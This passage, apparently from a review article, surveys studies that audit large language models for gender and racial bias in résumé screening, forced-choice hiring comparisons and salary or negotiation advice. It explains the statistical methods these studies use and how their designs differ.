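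Most pairs reveal nothing about gender, because the man and the woman get the same answer. The information is in the *discordant pairs*, where only one of the two advances. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. The remaining pairs cancel out, so the callback gap is:

(1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 923 / 48,048 = 0.0192, or +1.92 percentage points

McNemar's test shows whether chance could produce such a split. If gender made no difference, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour the man or the woman. Of 2,577 tosses, about 1,288 should favour the man, give or take 25. The actual number was 1,750, about 18 times that margin above the expected figure. The test expresses this as one number, where b and c are the two counts:

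χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (923 − 1)² / 2,577 ≈ 330

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. The counts for GPT-5.4-mini were 1,738 and 1,684, which gives 53² / 3,422, or about 0.8, well within the range of chance. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but eight came from each vacancy. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole vacancies 2,000 times, which put GPT-3.5-turbo's gap between 1.71 and 2.13 points.

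| Model | Callback gap (points) | Only the man advanced | Only the woman advanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +1.92 | 1,750 | 827 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.11 | 1,738 | 1,684 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.03 | 1,873 | 1,886 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.18 | 499 | 586 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.41 | 819 | 1,016 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 834 | 1,087 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | −0.63 | 1,200 | 1,502 |
| GLM-5.1 | −0.67 | 1,208 | 1,531 |
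| GPT-oss-120b | −0.68 | 1,681 | 2,008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.84 | 3,097 | 3,503 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −1.85 | 597 | 1,484 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −2.12 | 1,991 | 3,008 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −5.80 | 1,137 | 3,926 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favoured men. Ten later models favoured women, and the other two, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no reliable gap. Gemma's gap was so small that it lost significance after a correction for testing many models.

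Most of these gaps would have little effect on an employer's selection rates, but Claude 3 Haiku's would have a larger one. It advanced about 25 percent of applicants, so a gap of 5.80 points means it advanced roughly 22 percent of men and 28 percent of women, an impact ratio of about 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91 percent of applicants, and its impact ratio was about 0.98. However, it rejected about 10 percent of women and 8 percent of men, so women were about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

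Names can change individual decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the man and the woman different answers in 3,759 pairs, or 8 percent, but the differences balanced out. Some of these reversals may come from particular names, and others from borderline cases where any change to the text would tip the decision. Gao and colleagues did not swap one name for another of the same gender and race, so their data can't separate these two causes.

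The study covers only entry-level jobs, which the researchers identified by words such as "assistant" and "analyst" in the title. They also switched off GPT-5's hidden reasoning, which an employer might leave on, and this could have affected the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned reasoning on for two models, a small advantage for Black applicants in hiring scores almost disappeared, although they call this rerun exploratory.

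### Gender and race together

An, Huang and colleagues (2024) used random assignment instead of matched pairs in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*. They generated résumés with randomly chosen education, experience and skills, and added names that signalled gender and race. With enough résumés, the average qualifications of each group are the same. In the published study, which the researchers summarise in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), five models scored about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100.

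GPT-3.5 Turbo scored women about 0.45 points higher than men overall, but the gap was 0.22 points among White applicants and 0.68 among Black applicants. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. All five models favoured women and most penalised Black men, and the pattern held in both male-dominated and female-dominated jobs.

A difference of half a point out of 100 can affect who gets a callback, because many applicants score close to any cut-off. If an employer advanced everyone with at least 80 points, about 35 percent of applicants would pass. An and colleagues estimate that the callback gap would then be −1.4 percentage points among White applicants and −3.1 among Black applicants. These gaps are similar in size to the larger ones that Gao and colleagues found with yes-or-no answers.

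Invented résumés may lack the detail that real applicants provide. Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request. They used 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, and gave the models transcripts of the interviews. GPT-3.5 rated each applicant from 1 to 5. In the original pool, it gave the top score to a larger share of women than of men, but the estimate was imprecise, and the women might have been better qualified.

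To separate the two explanations, the researchers changed names, pronouns, titles and colleges to make eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four races. All eight models in the 2024 study then rated these versions. On average, they rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. A later account in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, covers 11 models and reports that many of the differences were only a few percentage points.

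Gaebler and colleagues tested whether the gaps arose because the prompt named a racially diverse Texas district, which might be expected to want a diverse staff. When they replaced its name with that of a mostly White district in West Virginia, GPT-3.5 showed similar gaps. The gaps also persisted when they reworded the prompt or left out the interviews. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing, but it comes from a single occupation in which most applicants were women.

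### Differences between occupations

*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025) had five models score real résumés on a five-point scale, across ten job categories from agriculture to finance. When names were the only cue, gender hardly affected the scores. Averaging the published scores over the ten categories, women scored higher than men by 0.06 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.02 with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.01 with GPT-4o, while men scored 0.01 higher with Llama 3.3 70B. The gender scores for GPT-4o-mini are best ignored because they are identical to GPT-4o's in every category, which looks like a copying error.

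Some categories showed larger differences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored women 0.20 points higher in agriculture and 0.16 higher in human resources, and GPT-4o scored men 0.08 higher in IT. But Wen and colleagues compared each gender with the original résumé rather than directly with the other gender, so it is unclear which of these differences are reliable.

They also tried suggesting gender by editing the applicant's described experience, and Llama's average advantage for women rose to 0.12 points. A model may respond more strongly to such a detail than to a name, but the edit also changes what the applicant has done, so gender is no longer the only difference being compared.

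An audit from Mexico, *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026), shows a clearer occupational pattern. The researchers created 2,350 CVs for each of six occupations, half for men and half for women, and had GPT-4o score them from 1 to 10. They then switched the first name and stated gender on every CV and had the model score it again. They submitted the CVs in batches of ten, so the model could compare applicants, but they reshuffled the batches between rounds.

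For truck drivers, women's CVs gained 0.151 points when relabelled as men's, and men's CVs gained 0.066 when relabelled as women's. Gender alone can't explain both gains. Most likely, scoring was slightly more generous to everyone in the second round. Averaging the results of the two switches removes any such shift. The table shows this average for each occupation, along with women's share of the highest-scoring 5 percent of CVs in the first round.

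| Occupation | Effect of a female label (points) | Women's share of the top 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Primary school teacher | +0.27 | 64% |
| Nurse | +0.25 | 72% |
| Cleaning supervisor | +0.14 | 64% |
| Chief financial officer | +0.09 | 54% |
| Software developer | +0.08 | 49% |
| Truck driver | −0.04 | 48% |

The advantage for women was largest in teaching and nursing, while for truck drivers the difference was small enough to be chance. But women also gained in finance and software, where a simple stereotype would favour men. Cruz and colleagues write in their introduction that a female label hurt men in software development, but their figures show a gain of 0.094 points. In the sentence tests, too, a model could lean towards women overall and still link particular jobs to particular genders.

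The last column shows that a small difference in average score can have a large effect on a shortlist. Women wrote half of the nursing CVs but 72 percent of those in the top 5 percent, although the female label raised scores by an average of only a quarter of a point out of 10. The top 5 percent is only about 118 CVs per occupation, so chance could easily explain the 54 percent for chief financial officers, but not the 72 percent for nurses.

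### Ranking by text similarity

Wilson and Caliskan's well-known 2024 study, *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, reached the opposite conclusion about gender using a different method. It treated hiring as a search problem and did not ask the model to judge applicants. The model turned each job description and résumé into a list of numbers, as in the word-embedding tests, and the résumés whose numbers were closest to the job description's ranked highest.

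The University of Washington reports that the three models its researchers tested favoured White-associated names 85 percent of the time and female-associated names 11 percent of the time. The models never favoured Black men's names over White men's. These percentages show how often a group came out ahead, not by how much, so they can't be compared with a callback gap of 1 or 2 points.

The study remains relevant to software that finds candidates by matching text. It is weak evidence about chat models that read an application and answer a question, because a name can make a résumé match a job description more closely even when the model isn't asked to assess the applicant. This difference in method could explain the difference in results, even between models of the same age.

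### Did the direction change after 2023?

Gao and colleagues interpret their results as a reversal between generations of models, because their only model from 2023 favoured men and every later model favoured women or neither gender. But one model is too few to establish how 2023 models behaved in general, and other audits suggest that many already favoured women. Gaebler and colleagues included Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023. Gerszberg and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini, Mistral and three sizes of Llama 2, and found that women were 14 percent more likely than men to be hired across all of them.

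Audits of GPT-3.5 have produced conflicting results. Wang and colleagues found that the November 2023 version favoured women in all three industries, and An and colleagues also found higher scores for women. However, Wang and colleagues cite *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) as finding that GPT-3.5 favoured male and White names. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two further studies, both of the June 2023 version. One found extensive gender and racial bias in résumé screening, and the other found none. OpenAI changed the model several times, which may explain some of the conflicting results, but differences between studies of the same version must come from the tests.

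This weakens the case for a reversal. Gao and colleagues identify their model only as GPT-3.5-turbo, with a May 2023 release date, and they may have used a later version. GPT-3.5-turbo's responses also didn't simply reproduce the behavior of human employers, since Kline and colleagues' field experiment found no average gender gap.

There is better evidence that gaps have become smaller. In Gao and colleagues' data, the four models from 2026 had gaps between −0.67 and +0.11 points, compared with −5.80 for Claude 3 Haiku and −1.85 for GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. Vohra and Ravikiran tested five current models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on job applications, loan applications and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. However, their hiring test asked for yes-or-no answers, which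 can change only when an applicant is near the model's cut-off, and its 12 base résumés may have included hardly any such applicants. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a Japanese audit, still found a preference for women, who scored 0.162 points higher than men across five models.

The most common explanation for the preference for women is that post-training, which developers use partly to reduce bias, might overcorrect by rewarding models for avoiding discrimination against women. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, offer this as a hypothesis and say the cause is unclear. An and colleagues suggest either overcorrection or training text that overrepresents certain social views. Gao and colleagues attribute the preference to post-training based on the order in which the models appeared, but they do not test this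 explanation.

They also argue that models that favour Black applicants tend to favour women, as one would expect if the same training caused both. Their published figures give this little support. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two gaps is about 0.3, and without GPT-3.5-turbo it is close to zero. Simple overcorrection also doesn't easily explain An and colleagues' results, because training that favoured historically disadvantaged groups should have helped Black men too.

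A direct test would be to run the same name-swap audit on one model before and after each stage of post-training. Gadhia and colleagues made a similar comparison using stories and found that OLMo 3 wrote about women more often after post-training. That makes the explanation plausible, but writing about women more often is different from preferring a woman's application to an identical one from a man.

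## Audits that make the model choose between a man and a woman

A model that scores applicants separately can give a man and a woman the same result. In a *forced choice*, the researcher shows the model two candidates in one prompt and asks which should get the interview, with no tie allowed. Two large audits of this kind reached conclusions that look incompatible. In one, the researchers reported that most models favour men, and in the other every model favoured women.

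### How a slight preference becomes a large gap

Suppose Maria, the accounts applicant, competes with David, whose record is as good as hers, and a model would rate her at 7.02 out of 10 and him at 7.00. Both get a 7 if the employer asks for separate scores in whole numbers, but the model picks Maria if it has to name one of them. Over 100 pairs with the same difference, the separate scores would show no gap, while the forced choice would go to the woman all 100 times. Randomness in the model's answers would reduce this imbalance. If the model gives the woman's name a probability of 52 percent in each pair and samples words in proportion to their probabilities, it would choose women about 52 times in 100, but at temperature zero it would choose them every time.

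In Gao and colleagues' audit of separate applications, Gemma 4 31B treated the man and the woman differently in only 1,085 of 48,048 pairs. The woman got the callback in 54 percent of those, for a callback gap of −0.18 points. If the model had had to choose one applicant in every pair, and had chosen the woman 54 percent of the time, the gap would have been −8 points.

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) shows the same exaggeration in pronoun tests. Counts of the pronouns a model chose changed more from prompt to prompt than the probabilities it gave them, because a small shift in probability can change which pronoun it chooses.

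Comparing answers directly can also reveal real differences that separate scores hide. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, scoring answers separately produced ties in 59.8 percent of pairs, while comparing them directly produced ties in 3.9 percent. Direct comparison also raised the grader's effective accuracy from 60.5 to 80.6 percent. But that gain depends on one answer being better, and gender audits deliberately use equally good candidates.

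Some researchers prefer comparisons because they consider them more sensitive to bias. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it judged people separately, and it cites research on humans to argue that relative decisions are the better test for discrimination. But comparison doesn't always show the larger gap. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used both methods on anonymised résumés that still contained cultural clues, and found the clearest gender gap when models scored the résumés and drew up a shortlist.

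*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026), which studied ethnicity rather than gender, is the best test of how forcing a choice affects the results. It gave nine open models pairs of résumés, one of which had an extra section on activities and interests, and varied whether the prompt allowed a tie. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one at least 94 percent of the time. Without that option, they overwhelmingly picked the first résumé, and comparisons with Anglo candidates produced an apparent selection ratio of 0.39, far below the four-fifths guideline. That low ratio disappeared when ties were allowed. Ties could hide a preference, but when the same models scored résumés separately, the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

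Even with the option to abstain, most models in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) still picked a winner in more than 10 percent of equally qualified pairs when they had demographic information. The models also wrongly rated White men as the stronger candidate less often than other groups, at a rate of 0.14 against an average of 0.24.

### Why each pair must run in both orders

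*Position bias* is a preference for a candidate because of the order in which the candidates appear. For example, a model that ignores gender and always picks the first candidate will choose the man in every comparison if the researcher always lists him first. This would look like extreme discrimination against women, and reversing the order would make it look like extreme discrimination against men. Averaging the results from both orders gives men and women 50 percent each, which correctly shows that the model has no gender preference.

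*Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) tested candidates in six orders. GPT-4 often gave a candidate a probability close to 0 or 1 of being chosen, although the researchers had designed the prompts to produce an even split.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) suggests an explanation. A language model that has no preference between two options, and no way to declare a tie, may always choose the first option or always choose the second. As evidence, the paper reports that statistical models of a language model's preferences predicted its new choices better when they averaged over both orders of the options.

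A model that nearly always names the first candidate will choose each gender about 50 percent of the time when results are averaged over both candidate orders, even if it would favour one gender in another format. An average near 50 percent is therefore good evidence of neutrality only when position bias is modest.

### Six models, 332,044 advertisements and no résumés

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi took 332,044 job advertisements from National Career Services, an Indian government portal, and gave each one to six open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The prompt included no résumés. It mentioned two applicants, Mr. X and Ms. X, "both having same skills and background", and asked which one the model would call for an interview. Llama 3.1 declined to choose about 6 percent of the time, and the other models almost never declined.

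The main version of the prompt put Mr. X first, and the researchers reversed the order as a check. The table gives the share of choices that went to the woman in each version and the simple average of the two. The last column is a measure of occupational segregation.

| Model | Man first | Woman first | Average | Segregation index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% | 51% | 33% |
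| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% | 18% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41% | 25% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% | 70% | 21% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% | 86% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% | 93% | 38% |

In Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's audit, only two of the six models, Qwen and Llama 3.1, clearly favoured men when the results were averaged over both orders (man first and woman first). Even with the man first, three models chose the woman more than half the time. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that most models tend to favour men.

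Ministral chose whoever came first about 99 percent of the time, so its 1.4 percent result is almost no evidence about gender. Llama 3 also had a strong position bias, but it still showed a preference for women. It chose the second person 73 percent of the time when that was the woman and less than 1 percent of the time when it was the man.

The segregation index measures how differently a model distributes men and women across occupations. Each occupation has a percentage of the women's recommendations and a percentage of the men's. The index is half the sum of the absolute differences between these percentages, which equals the share of women who would have to switch occupations to match the men's distribution. If 70 percent of the women's recommendations were in nursing and 30 percent in construction, compared with 40 and 60 percent of the men's, the index would be (30 + 30) / 2 = 30 percent.

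A model that recommends women for very few jobs can have a high index by chance. To compare the models fairly, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi took the probability that each model gave to "Ms." and moved the cut-off until women received half of the recommendations. The table shows the index at that cut-off. For Llama 3.1, the index was 25 percent there but only 8 percent in the model's actual answers, which matched its probabilities only loosely.

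Llama 3.1 still chose the woman less often for stereotypically male jobs, picking her for 31 percent of construction and extraction jobs and 50 percent of personal care and service jobs. About 2 percent of the advertisements specified a man or a woman, and the model usually chose accordingly, but the occupational pattern remained when the researchers removed those advertisements.

The words in a job advertisement predicted about half of the variation in Llama 3.1's probability of choosing the woman. That probability was 7.6 points higher when the advertisement mentioned career counselling skills and 5.6 points higher when it mentioned writing skills. The model was also more likely to choose the woman when the advertisement mentioned empathy or flexible schedules, and more likely to choose the man when it mentioned supervision, travel or night shifts.

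### The posted-wage gap, step by step

About a third of the advertisements gave a salary range. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used the midpoint of each range to test whether Llama 3.1 chose women for lower-paid jobs. These were salaries employers posted, not ones the model recommended. The researchers repeated the comparison on the same 89,660 advertisements, controlling for more factors each time.

| What the comparison holds constant | Pay where the model chose the woman, relative to where it chose the man |
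| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −3.0% |
| Occupation and state | +3.5% |
| Occupation, state and month | +2.6% |
| The same, plus job type, education, experience, sector and type of employer | −0.3% |
| The same, but comparing only within each combination of occupation and state | −0.2% |

Across all recommendations (first row), jobs for which Llama 3.1 chose women paid 3 percent less than jobs for which it chose men. Among advertisements for the same occupation, after also adjusting for differences between states (second row), the jobs for which it chose women paid more.

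A model can choose women for the better-paid jobs within each occupation and still choose them for lower-paid jobs overall. In an invented example, software jobs pay about 500,000 rupees a year and teaching jobs about 300,000, with 100 advertisements for each. The model chooses women for 30 of the software jobs and 60 of the teaching jobs, and within each occupation the women's jobs pay 10,000 rupees more than the men's. The women's jobs still average about 377,000 rupees and the men's about 427,000, because most of the women are in teaching.

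The advantage within occupations vanished when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi controlled for job characteristics, and the last two estimates cannot be distinguished from zero. They attribute most of this change to job type. Llama 3.1 was more likely to recommend women for full-time positions than for internships or part-time work, which pay less. This is the opposite of what the stereotype that women work part-time would predict.

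The final zero means that Llama 3.1 did not steer women towards the worse-paid of two otherwise similar jobs. The original 3 percent still matters, because a platform that used the model to decide which vacancies to show people would show women different kinds of work, which would pay slightly less on average.

The researchers did this breakdown only for Llama 3.1, and the pay gap varied widely across the other models. When the cut-off was set so that women received half of the recommendations, and nothing else was held constant, women's jobs paid about 9 percent less than men's under Llama 3.1 and Granite, 48 percent less under Gemma, and 16 percent more under Llama 3.

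### Twenty-two models and 70 professions

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave the models much more to read. Thirteen models wrote 700 CVs and 700 job descriptions, ten of each for each of 70 professions. Each of 22 models then received a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and had to choose the more qualified candidate. Rozado ran every pair again with the names swapped, so that each CV appeared once under each gender and each gender came first once.

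The 22 models chose the woman in 56.9 percent of about 30,700 valid answers, and each model favoured women by a statistically significant margin. The pooled results for each profession also significantly favoured women, except in carpentry, where the lean towards women was small enough to be chance. The preference tended to be stronger in professions with a higher share of women (correlation 0.48).

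The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models chose the first candidate 63.5 percent of the time, and this preference was significant in 21 of the 22 models. Since both genders came first equally often, the two averages imply that women won about 70 percent of comparisons when listed first and 43 percent when listed second.

Rozado also varied the gender cues:

- Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised women's share of the choices from 56.9 to 58.9 percent.
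- Replacing the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", and alternating which label each gender received, produced an even split. This confirms that the names had caused the gap.
- Adding "he/him" or "she/her" to only one candidate's name raised that candidate's chance of winning to 53 percent. Both men and women benefited, so the models seem to have rewarded the pronouns themselves as well as responding to gender.

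When the models rated the same CVs one at a time, the gap nearly disappeared. Rozado's preprint *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) reports average ratings of 8.65 out of 10 for women and 8.61 for men. No individual model had a significant gap. The result closely resembles the case of Maria and David, since a difference of 0.04 points in the ratings accompanied a difference of nearly 14 percentage points in the choices.

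The CVs were close in quality because similar prompts had produced them all, so a candidate's name or the order of the CVs could most easily decide the outcome. Rozado argues that finalists for a real job are often just as close. That is a fair defence for the last round of hiring, but a first screen of 200 applicants contains many pairs in which one candidate is clearly stronger.

*Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a follow-up for the Manhattan Institute think tank, extended the design beyond hiring. Rozado had 20 newer models choose between a man and a woman for twelve desirable outcomes, such as a promotion or a mortgage, and twelve undesirable ones, such as a layoff or an eviction. Women received 56.4 percent of the desirable outcomes, or 54.1 percent when only the names indicated gender. The undesirable outcomes were split almost evenly, with 51.3 percent going to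 men.

This result rules out the possibility that the models name women more often whatever the question. It also doesn't fit a general tendency to protect women, which should have led the models to choose men clearly more often for layoffs and evictions. The models chose the first candidate 57.2 percent of the time, a weaker position bias than in the first study, and the bias was largely absent for undesirable outcomes.

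### A test in several rounds

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hire Me or Not?*, asked the model a series of questions about each pair, because a single choice doesn't show whether it would rate the chosen person as able to do the job. They took 62 occupations from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, along with the skills, knowledge and abilities most often listed for each. The resulting dataset has 73,500 prompts.

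The researchers tell the model only the candidates' names and that they are neighbours. They first ask whether each person has a particular attribute, for example whether Shirley has knowledge of mathematics. They pass every "yes" on to the next round, where they ask whether each person is qualified for the occupation. They then ask who is more qualified, allowing "unknown" as an answer, and finally who "was" a member of the occupation, allowing "both" or "neither" as well.

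Two measures compare these answers. *Confirmation* is high when the model chooses someone it has already called qualified. *Consistency* is high when the model gives the same answer to the last two questions despite the extra neutral options. The researchers treat high consistency as a sign of bias.

GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 2 70B almost never answered "unknown" to the first of those two questions, but answered "neither" to the second 82 and 71 percent of the time, respectively. The extra options probably explain part of this change. But the wording also changed, and "neither" may have been a sensible answer to the second question, since two neighbours' skills don't show that either of them was ever a plumber.

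Cases in which a model called both people unqualified but still picked one are more revealing. For each occupation, Zhang and colleagues took the rate at which this favoured the woman and subtracted the rate at which it favoured the man, so positive scores favour women. GPT-3.5-turbo scored +0.84 for politicians and +0.32 for doctors, but −0.62 for mechanics and −0.66 for pilots. Every GPT-4o-mini score larger than 0.2 in either direction favoured women, including those for dentists and surgeons. Llama 2's scores were all small. The models behaved more neutrally in control tests that paired two men or two women.

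### Why the two large audits seem to disagree

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's audit differs from Rozado's first study in almost every part of the design.

| | Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Rozado |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Six open models of similar size | 22 models, from small open ones to leading commercial ones |
| Candidate information | None beyond "same skills and background" | Two full CVs |
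| Gender cue | "Mr." and "Ms." | First names |
| Job text | Real advertisements, typically 65 words | Model-written descriptions of 300 to 800 words |
| Country | India | None in particular |
| Order in the main result | Man always first | Each gender first once |

The order of the candidates is the best-supported explanation, because Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested it. Putting the woman first raised the share of choices that went to her in all six models, though barely in Llama 3.1. Much of the disagreement disappears when both orders are weighted equally. Gemma 2 9B, which Rozado also tested, favoured women in both studies.

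The choice of models also matters. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have the same developer and size, but with identical prompts one chose women 86 percent of the time on average and the other 41 percent. Size is a less likely cause of differences between models, because Rozado found no significant relationship between size and gender preference, although that test sorted models only into large and small.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the wording of a job posting can put women at a disadvantage. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six open models acting as recruiters scored women 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale when the posting used "agentic" language, the assertive and competitive style that people associate with men. Men's scores did not change. However, nobody has compared the Indian advertisements with Rozado's descriptions in this way.

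The instructions around the job text can matter even more. Given the same advertisements and the same two applicants, Llama 3.1 chose women 11 percent of the time when Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi told it to adopt a disagreeable personality, and 95 percent of the time when they told it to adopt one open to new experiences.

There is only indirect evidence on whether the country affects the result. The Japanese audit, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, shows that a preference for women also appears in non-Western job applications. A direct test would use the same models and CVs and change only the country.

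The amount of candidate information is a plausible cause, but neither audit tested it. A model that sees only "Mr. X" and "Ms. X" has little besides the job to base its choice on, so stereotypes about the job could have more influence. Wang and colleagues' experiment with shortened résumés gives some reason to doubt this, but the models in that experiment scored applicants one at a time and always had at least part of a real résumé.

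## Experiments on salary, negotiation and promotion advice

In most experiments on pay, models suggested a lower figure for a woman than for a man with the same profile. Some of these models had not favored men, or had even favored women, when other researchers asked them whom to interview.

### How researchers probe pay

A pay probe is a name-swap audit in which the researcher asks the model for a salary figure. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) used one of the simplest versions. The user stated their sex, said they were applying for a junior or senior specialist position in a field such as law or medicine in Denver in 2024, and asked what annual base salary to request as an opening offer. The model had to reply with only a dollar amount.

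A model may suggest a different salary each time it is asked the same question, so researchers repeat the question and compare averages. Suppose a model suggests $90,000 for Maria in 25 of 30 answers and $95,000 in the other five, while for David it suggests $90,000 in 20 answers and $95,000 in ten. Her mean is $90,833 and his is $91,667, a gap of about $833. Because models tend to answer in round numbers, the median is $90,000 for both, and a study that compares only medians can miss a gap like this.

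The number of times a researcher repeats a question determines how small a gap they can detect. If a model's answers to one question have a standard deviation of $5,000, then with 30 answers per gender a gap of up to about $2,500 could easily be chance. With 10,000 answers per gender, the limit drops to about $140. Very large studies therefore find statistically significant differences in almost every comparison, and the size of a gap matters more than its significance.

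Some researchers also ask models for a salary range and compare the widths. For example, a model might give Maria a range of $85,000 to $100,000 and David a range of $85,000 to $110,000.

The effect of a low salary figure also depends on whom the model is helping. When Maria asks what to request, a low figure hurts the person asking, and she may never know that David got a higher one. A low figure saves her future employer money if it asks what to offer, but the employer decides whether to use the figure and can check its offers for a gap between men and women. Paying her less because of her sex would be disparate treatment.

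### 86,000 requests for negotiation advice

Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, ran the largest study of advice to candidates, with 86,000 queries in two experiments. They based the prompts for the first, exploratory experiment on questions that mid-level and senior professionals had asked an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. The user in each prompt was a man or a woman, aged 35 or 45, who worked as a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant. The prompt stated the user's gender and gave little other information, so it put few constraints on the model's advice.

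Across 6,000 queries, men received higher salary recommendations in all six combinations of age and occupation. The average gap was $2,408, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $2,097 to $2,720.

In the second experiment, Born and colleagues sent 20,000 queries to each of four models. They registered their predictions in advance and signalled gender only through first names and matching pronouns. Each model recommended a target salary and a range, then ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate, from equity to parental leave.

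All four models recommended higher targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest, at $1,594. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between. On a $150,000 salary, the smallest and largest gaps would be about 1 and 11 percent. The pooled gap was $5,820, but Claude accounts for more than two thirds of it, and the two models in the middle must have averaged only about $2,900. Born and colleagues put more weight on the fact that all four models favored men than on the pooled figure.

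The salary recommendations for men and women still overlapped a great deal. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the recommendations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen recommendation for a man would be higher than a randomly chosen one for a woman 54 to 65 percent of the time.

Three of these models were also tested in Gao and colleagues' audit of separate applications. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no reliable callback gap, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly favoured women. But all three advised men to ask for more money than women. The two studies used different jobs and prompts, but the contrast suggests that finding no bias against women in a model's hiring decisions is weak evidence that its salary advice is fair to them.

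The models also suggested wider salary ranges to men. GPT-5.4-mini's ranges averaged $57,618 from bottom to top for men and $55,093 for women, and Claude's averaged $60,596 and $53,704. Born and colleagues conclude that the models encouraged men to consider a broader set of outcomes, but the wider ranges may result from higher salary targets rather than a separate difference in treatment. For example, if a model sets its range at 15 percent either side of the target, a higher target produces a wider range.

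### What the models told men and women to negotiate

In the ranking task, the models placed flexibility and care higher for women, and money and mobility higher for men. Born and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means a term ranked higher for women. The last column of the table uses each ratio to estimate how often a term would reach the top half of the list for women if it did so for 50 percent of men. This assumes the ratio holds at that point in the list.

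| Term to negotiate | Odds ratio | Share of women for whom it would reach the top half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance package | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

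Ten of the 25 terms ranked significantly higher for women and 14 ranked significantly higher for men. Only wellness programmes showed no reliable difference. This result is partly due to the ranking format, as it would be with a forced choice, because moving remote work up the list pushes another term down.

The open-ended experiment did not have this problem, and it showed a similar pattern. The models mentioned standard benefits such as health insurance and retirement plans about equally often to men and women. But advice to women contained 80 percent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 percent of those of parental leave, while advice to men contained 61 percent of the mentions of equity and 89 percent of those of client engagement. These percentages show how the mentions were divided between women and men, not how often each topic came up in the 6,000 answers.

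To test whether the differences followed traditional family roles, Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults to rate each of the 25 terms on a scale from breadwinner to caregiver. They compared these ratings with how much more importance the models gave each term for men than for women. The more people associated a term with caregiving, the more the models tended to favour it for women (correlation −0.71, confidence interval −0.86 to −0.45). The estimate is imprecise because there were only 25 terms, but the relationship appeared in all four models.

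The study has several limits. The profiles were sparse, and a model given a candidate's record, current salary and wishes might rely less on gender. Born and colleagues used only stereotypically White names, so the results may not apply to women and men with other names. The prompts were in English and set in the United States, where employers negotiate over parental leave that the law guarantees in many other countries. The experiments also can't show which stage of training caused the differences.

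Most importantly, nobody acted on the advice. If a woman asked for $2,408 less, her employer agreed to exactly that, and her salary then rose by 3 percent a year, she would lose about $27,600 over ten years. Each of those conditions is uncertain. Born and colleagues cite decades of research in which people's expectations before a negotiation affected its result. An effect on pay is therefore plausible, but they did not measure one.

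### Other tests of advice to candidates

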